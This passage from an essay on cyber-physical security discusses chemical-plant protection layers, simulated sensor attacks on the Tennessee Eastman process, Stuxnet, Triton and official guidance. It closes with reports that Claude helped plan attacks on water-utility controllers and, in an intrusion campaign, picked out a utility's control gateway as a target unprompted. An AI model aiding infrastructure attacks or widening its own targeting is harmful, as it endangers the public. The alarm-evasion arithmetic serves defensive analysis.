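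The model might choose a place that is unsafe or out of reach, so Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues also plan a separate check on its choice. They had not yet evaluated the complete design. The design could help a drone that is already hovering safely, but a language model would respond too slowly for one that has lost control of its tilt.

### What vehicle rules require

UN Regulation No. 155 sets cybersecurity requirements for cars in the European Union, Japan and other countries that apply it. Manufacturers must assess the risks to each type of vehicle, reduce them with proportionate measures, and test whether those measures work. Vehicles must have measures to detect and prevent attacks, and must record data suitable for investigating them later. The regulation's list of threats includes forged satellite signals.

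The regulation requires most of the response to come from the manufacturer, which has to monitor for new attacks and deal with vulnerabilities within a "reasonable timeframe". A response of this kind, such as Chrysler's 2015 recall, can protect the rest of a fleet but comes far too late for the car under attack. The regulation also asks for measures to detect and recover from attacks that block a vehicle's communications, but it sets no deadline in seconds.

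Regulation No. 157 also requires that attacks not impair automated lane keeping, and it accepts compliance with No. 155 as evidence of this. Neither regulation specifies how quickly a car must regain correct control after an attack begins, so manufacturers have to work out whether a particular car has, for example, half a second or five seconds.

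## Industrial plants

A large chemical reactor may have many hours to recover from an attack, while a car may have half a second. Resilience is therefore most likely to be enough in slow industrial plants. Chemical plants also have several separate safeguards, which engineers developed for accidents long before they worried about cyberattacks.

### Layers of protection

Suppose the pressure in a reactor starts to rise. The control computer adjusts valves to lower it. If that fails, an alarm sounds and an operator steps in. If the pressure reaches a higher limit, a safety instrumented system trips the plant, cutting off the feed and stopping the process. This system has its own sensors, logic and shut-off valves, so it does not depend on the control computer. If the pressure still rises, a relief valve opens. Walls and basins around the equipment limit the harm from anything that escapes.

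| Layer | What it responds to | Needs a computer? | Can an attacker on the network reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process control | The gap between a reading and its target | Yes | Yes |
| Alarms and operators | A reading past a limit, or anything odd on the screen | Usually | Yes, by falsifying the screen |
| Safety instrumented system | A reading past a limit, from its own sensors | Usually a separate one | Only if someone has connected it |
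| Relief valve | The pressure itself | No | No |
| Containment | Nothing, because it is always in place | No | No |

The first two layers correct errors that they observe, as in the argument by Tan, Esfandiari and colleagues. The safety system needs a true reading but no diagnosis, because it reacts to danger instead of error, much like a Simplex monitor. A relief valve doesn't even need a reading, because a spring holds it shut until the gas pressure is high enough to push it open.

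Segovia-Ferreira, Rubio-Hernan and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Cyber-Resilience Approaches for Cyber-Physical Systems*, correctly object that the safety mechanisms of control systems cannot detect deliberate attacks. But a trip or a relief valve can stop an attack's effect without detecting the attack.

The more serious problem is that engineers justify these layers by multiplying probabilities, which assumes that the layers fail independently. Suppose the control system loses control of the pressure once in 10 years, operators miss one such event in 10, the safety system fails one time in 100, and so does the relief valve. A disaster should then happen about once in a million years. But if an attacker makes the control system misbehave, falsifies the operators' screens and disables the safety system, only the relief valve remains, and one attempt in 100 ends in disaster.

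Relief valves have limits because designers size them for the events they have thought of. In 2007, a reactor at T2 Laboratories in Florida lost its cooling, and its relief system could not relieve the pressure from the runaway reaction. The explosion killed four people. That was an accident, but an attacker might create conditions that exceed a valve's capacity.

### A reactor with hours to spare

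*Attacks Against Process Control Systems* (Cárdenas, Amin and colleagues, 2011) makes the best case for resilience in a slow process. It simulates attacks on a simplified version of the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard chemical-engineering benchmark. The reactor normally runs at 2,700 kPa, about 27 times atmospheric pressure, and is unsafe above 3,000 kPa. The simulated attacks target the sensors for the production rate, the reactor pressure and the share of one ingredient in the waste gas.

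| Attack on one sensor | Result |
|---|---|
| False production rate or ingredient share | Pressure stays below 3,000 kPa |
| Lowest possible pressure reading | Pressure passes 3,000 kPa after about 19 hours |
| Pressure reading halved | Pressure passes 3,000 kPa after about 13 hours |
| Signal blocked for 20 hours | Pressure never exceeds 2,900 kPa in 20 runs |

A false low pressure reading is dangerous because the controller responds by closing the valve that lets gas out. (Oddly, the halved reading caused danger sooner than the lowest possible one, although the paper describes extreme readings as the most damaging.)

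The defence uses a linear model of the reactor to predict each reading, and a cumulative alarm of the kind described earlier. For the pressure sensor, the rule is

S(k) = max(0, S(k−1) + |reading − prediction| − 4.1)

and the alarm sounds when S exceeds 10,000. A halved reading is wrong by about 1,350 kPa, so S passes the limit at the eighth reading. The controller then uses the model's prediction instead of the sensor, which is a simple form of shallow recovery.

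In the test with the halved reading, the alarm sounded about 40 minutes after the attack began, and the pressure stayed safe. Detection and response took about 5% of the 13 hours available.

With that much time, the designer can use a very insensitive alarm. In 1,000 simulated 40-hour runs without an attack, there were no false alarms. Cárdenas and colleagues then made the alarms ten times as sensitive to see what a false alarm would do. The controller sometimes switched to the model unnecessarily, but the pressure never rose above 2,794 kPa. They intended the automatic response only to protect the plant until a person could investigate, which they thought could take a couple of hours.

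Attackers who knew the alarm rule could avoid triggering it, but they could not make the plant unsafe. The reported detection times imply a reading about every six minutes, or 200 in 20 hours. To stay hidden for 20 hours with a constant bias, an attacker can shift the pressure reading by at most 10,000/200 + 4.1, or about 54 kPa. The true pressure would then be about 54 kPa too high, well within the margin of 300 kPa. An attacker who falsifies the readings mostly near the end can shift them further, but the reactor then has little time to respond.

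These results support the claim that this plant is resilient, but they also show that much of the resilience comes from the plant itself. Cárdenas and colleagues describe the reactor as unusually well behaved because it follows the linear model closely even when disturbed, and they warn that many large control systems are less resilient by design.

### The full benchmark

Later work on the same benchmark is less reassuring. In *Resilience of Process Control Systems to Cyber-Physical Attacks*, Krotofil and Cárdenas (2013) used the full Tennessee Eastman model, which has 41 measurements and 11 valves and is much less linear. They fixed each of 16 sensors at the low end of its ordinary range, then at the high end, while the feed composition varied at random.

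Of these 32 attacks, 24 shut the plant down, taking between about 20 minutes and 8 hours. Nine took less than two hours, so a person who needed that long to respond would have been too late. One attack took 8 minutes when the false reading was more extreme.

The full model also changes which sensor matters most. The 2011 advice, based on the simplified model, was to protect the pressure sensor first. In the full model, a falsely low pressure reading took 8 hours to cause a shutdown, longer than any other successful attack. A false temperature reading took about 20 minutes, because the reaction speeds up exponentially with temperature and the valve that releases gas is too small to compensate.

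Krotofil and Cárdenas blocked a plant's pressure signal for 10 hours at a time. Depending on when the block began, the effect ranged from negligible to a shutdown. *CPS* (2014) therefore studies how an attacker could recognise a good moment to attack while the plant is running.

Most of these shutdowns would be expensive but not catastrophic. The simulated plant shuts down automatically when it passes a safety limit, so the attacks defeated the control system but not this safeguard. Similarly, in the fertilizer-plant study, the recovery procedure failed but an emergency shutdown protected the boiler.

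Keeping a plant further from its limits would give people more time but raise operating costs. Krotofil and Cárdenas cite an estimate that a 100 kPa safety margin raises the benchmark's operating cost by about 5%.

Defenders of a large reactor may also have much less time to respond than its normal behaviour suggests. Abbas and colleagues tested a simulated chemical plant and found that, in the cases where recovery came too late, the median time left when the alarm sounded was 18 seconds. In *Safety Graph*, Podder, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) write that the prescribed response to a fault, such as switching equipment to maintenance mode, can give an attacker a new way in.

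### Stuxnet

Stuxnet is a test case for control that corrects observed errors, because it hid the errors from operators. The malware, discovered in 2010, changed the speed of Iranian uranium centrifuges while operators saw normal readings. It may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. According to Cárdenas and colleagues, it reprogrammed the industrial controllers, hid the new code from anyone who inspected them, and could spread on USB sticks to computers with no network connection.

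The damage built up over months, so the defenders had far more time than in the reactor study. The extra time did not help them, because the screens showed no error to correct and the breakdowns could be mistaken for ordinary wear.

Cárdenas and colleagues argued, more hopefully, that attackers can hide their code but not their goal, because false data will not match the expected behaviour of the process. This holds if the attacker falsifies one reading and leaves the rest alone, but not if the attacker replays a recording of normal operation, which does match the expected behaviour.

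The remedy is a measurement that the attacker cannot reach. Krotofil and Cárdenas built a small version of this with a real Siemens controller, which they reprogrammed to show operators old data. A separate computer compared the readings entering the controller with those going to the screen, and raised an alarm when they differed. This works if the attacker has corrupted only the controller. If the readings were false before they reached it, the two sets would match and no alarm would sound. For centrifuges, a speed gauge with its own wiring would have been a stronger check.

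Stuxnet is also evidence against relying on software safeguards. An earlier version interfered with a digital system meant to protect the centrifuges from excess pressure. A drive physically unable to exceed the safe speed would have prevented damage from overspeeding, whatever commands the controllers received, though it would not have prevented every kind of damage.

### Triton

In 2017, intruders reached the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. These controllers are supposed to work when all the software below them has failed. They shut the plant down in June and again in August, for no apparent reason. After the second shutdown, investigators found malware, now called Triton, that could rewrite the controllers' programs from a computer on the plant's network.

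Nobody was hurt. Each safety controller runs three processors in parallel and compares them, and the intruders' changes apparently failed one of these checks. The controller then tripped the plant, as its designers intended in case of doubt. But the protection worked because the attackers made a mistake, which defenders cannot count on.

With better code, the attackers could have left the safety system running and reporting normal operation, but unable to shut down the process. An attack on the ordinary control system could then have pushed the process past its limits. Krotofil and Cárdenas had described this combination four years earlier and warned that it could make a reactor explode.

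Triton therefore weakens the case for robust designs implemented in software, as well as for resilient ones. A safety system, a Simplex monitor and a barrier filter can all keep a plant safe without diagnosing an attack, but only if the attacker cannot rewrite them.

The safety controllers had a physical defence, a key switch that can block changes to the program, but someone had left it in the position that allows changes. A relief valve has no switch that can be left in the wrong position, although staff can still forget to maintain it.

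### Starting from the worst outcome

Idaho National Laboratory developed a method called consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering, which assumes that a skilled attacker will get in. It has four steps:

1. Managers and engineers choose the few outcomes that the organisation could not accept, such as a toxic release.
2. They map the equipment, software, suppliers and people on which those outcomes depend.
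3. They take the attacker's side and work out what access and knowledge each outcome would require.
4. They change the plant so that the attack no longer leads to that outcome, preferably by physical means.

The last step is robustness by design, which here means changing the plant instead of the controller. The water tank that Abbas and colleagues flooded is an easy case. An overflow pipe near the top, wide enough for the full inflow and leading to a spare basin, would have prevented the spill without any alarm or recovery.

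The Tennessee Eastman reactor is harder to protect. A mechanical stop could prevent the gas valve from closing completely, so a false low reading could not trap all the gas inside. But the valve would then constantly release raw material, and Krotofil and Cárdenas found that such losses have the largest effect on the plant's operating costs. The stop would also do little against the fast attack on the temperature sensor, because the valve is too small. Protecting against that attack would require a larger relief system or a reactor that holds less material.

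Such changes cost much less during design than in an existing plant. Cárdenas and colleagues note that even a software upgrade may need months of planning to take a system offline, and replacing a vessel or a vent is a bigger job. There may be no room for a second basin. Some hazards cannot be removed because the dangerous substance is the product. A relief valve on a vessel of toxic gas prevents an explosion by releasing the gas, so the plant also needs a way to neutralise it.

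One advantage of older plants is that they may still contain relays and mechanical trips that no network can reach, though modernisation often replaces these with small computers. Segovia-Ferreira and colleagues consider it a weakness that many responses to attacks are hardwired and cannot be reconfigured, but I think this is a strength in the last line of defence, because an attacker cannot reconfigure them either.

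Segovia-Ferreira and colleagues also favour resilience because they think nobody can prevent every risk. This is a limited objection to consequence-driven engineering, because the method covers only a few outcomes and leaves the rest to ordinary security and recovery.

### Official guidance on learned components

In voluntary joint guidance from 2025, CISA and its partner agencies advise keeping learned components away from the upper layers of protection. They write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial plants, because the models are not reliable enough and can invent data. They also note that learned systems may be too slow for some control tasks and may not meet safety certification standards.

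When learned components take part in control, the agencies recommend that operators set performance and safety limits at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. Operators should also test how the learned components fail before installing them, and include those failures in their safety procedures. Where possible, the plant should send data out to the model without giving the model's computers permanent access to the plant's systems.

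This works well when a learned controller recovers badly, which is the third premise of Tan, Esfandiari and colleagues' argument. It helps less with hidden errors, because a conventional controller that takes over will receive the same false readings. The agencies also warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the manual control skills that Ukraine's crews needed in 2015.

The agencies also write that software safety thresholds can move from fixed values to anomaly detection as operators gain experience, which seems to point the other way. Anomaly detection could be useful as an additional alarm, but if it replaced a fixed limit, the safeguard would need a sound model of normal behaviour as well as the one true reading that a fixed limit needs.

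### Attackers with capable AI models

Stuxnet and Triton took rare expertise to build. Their developers had to understand a particular make of controller and, for Stuxnet, the exact configuration of one plant. Krotofil and Cárdenas found the effects of their simulated attacks hard to predict, and expected that a real attacker would have to spy on a plant first or risk failing on the first attempt. The difficulty of such attacks has protected many plants with weak defences.

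The NSA and its partners found that AI-generated scripts greatly reduce the time and expertise needed to build a working attack, according to ITPro's *'An evolution in threat actor capabilities'*. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* reports that the tools can read and change a controller's program. The agencies' August 2026 advisory on Siemens controllers lists the chemical industry among the sectors most targeted, Tom's Hardware's *US authorities say Siemens controllers used for water and other infrastructure* reports.

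*Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) describes tests in which Anthropic's Claude could help plan attacks on controllers that water utilities use. Intruders have also tried this in practice, during a campaign against Mexican government bodies in 2025 and 2026. Claude identified a water utility's gateway to its control systems as a valuable target without being told to look for it. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* reports that the attempt to get through the gateway failed, and that the security company Dragos found no new industrial attack technique.

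*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites a March 2026 finding by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that, within 18 months, the best public models went from almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company network to completing more than half of it. The centre added that the models' attacks were noisy and fairly easy to detect, but it would be unwise to design a plant assuming they will stay noisy.

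Attacking a process well still takes knowledge of the particular plant as well as general skill. Abbas and colleagues' tool uses a language model to propose attacks and tests them on a copy of the plant's controller. When the tool lacked a detailed model of the plant's rules and patterns from its operating records, the share of scenarios that left the plant unable to recover fell from 76% to 14%. Engineering documents and operating data are therefore worth protecting, as CISA also advises. A company that collects such data in one place to train its own models makes the data easier to steal.

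Designers should now assume that a moderately skilled attacker can learn how a plant works, and may need less time to prepare than the nine months of suspicious activity before the Polish attack. Defences that rely on the attacker not understanding the process will weaken as the models improve, but better models do not change physical safeguards such as relief valves and overflow pipes.
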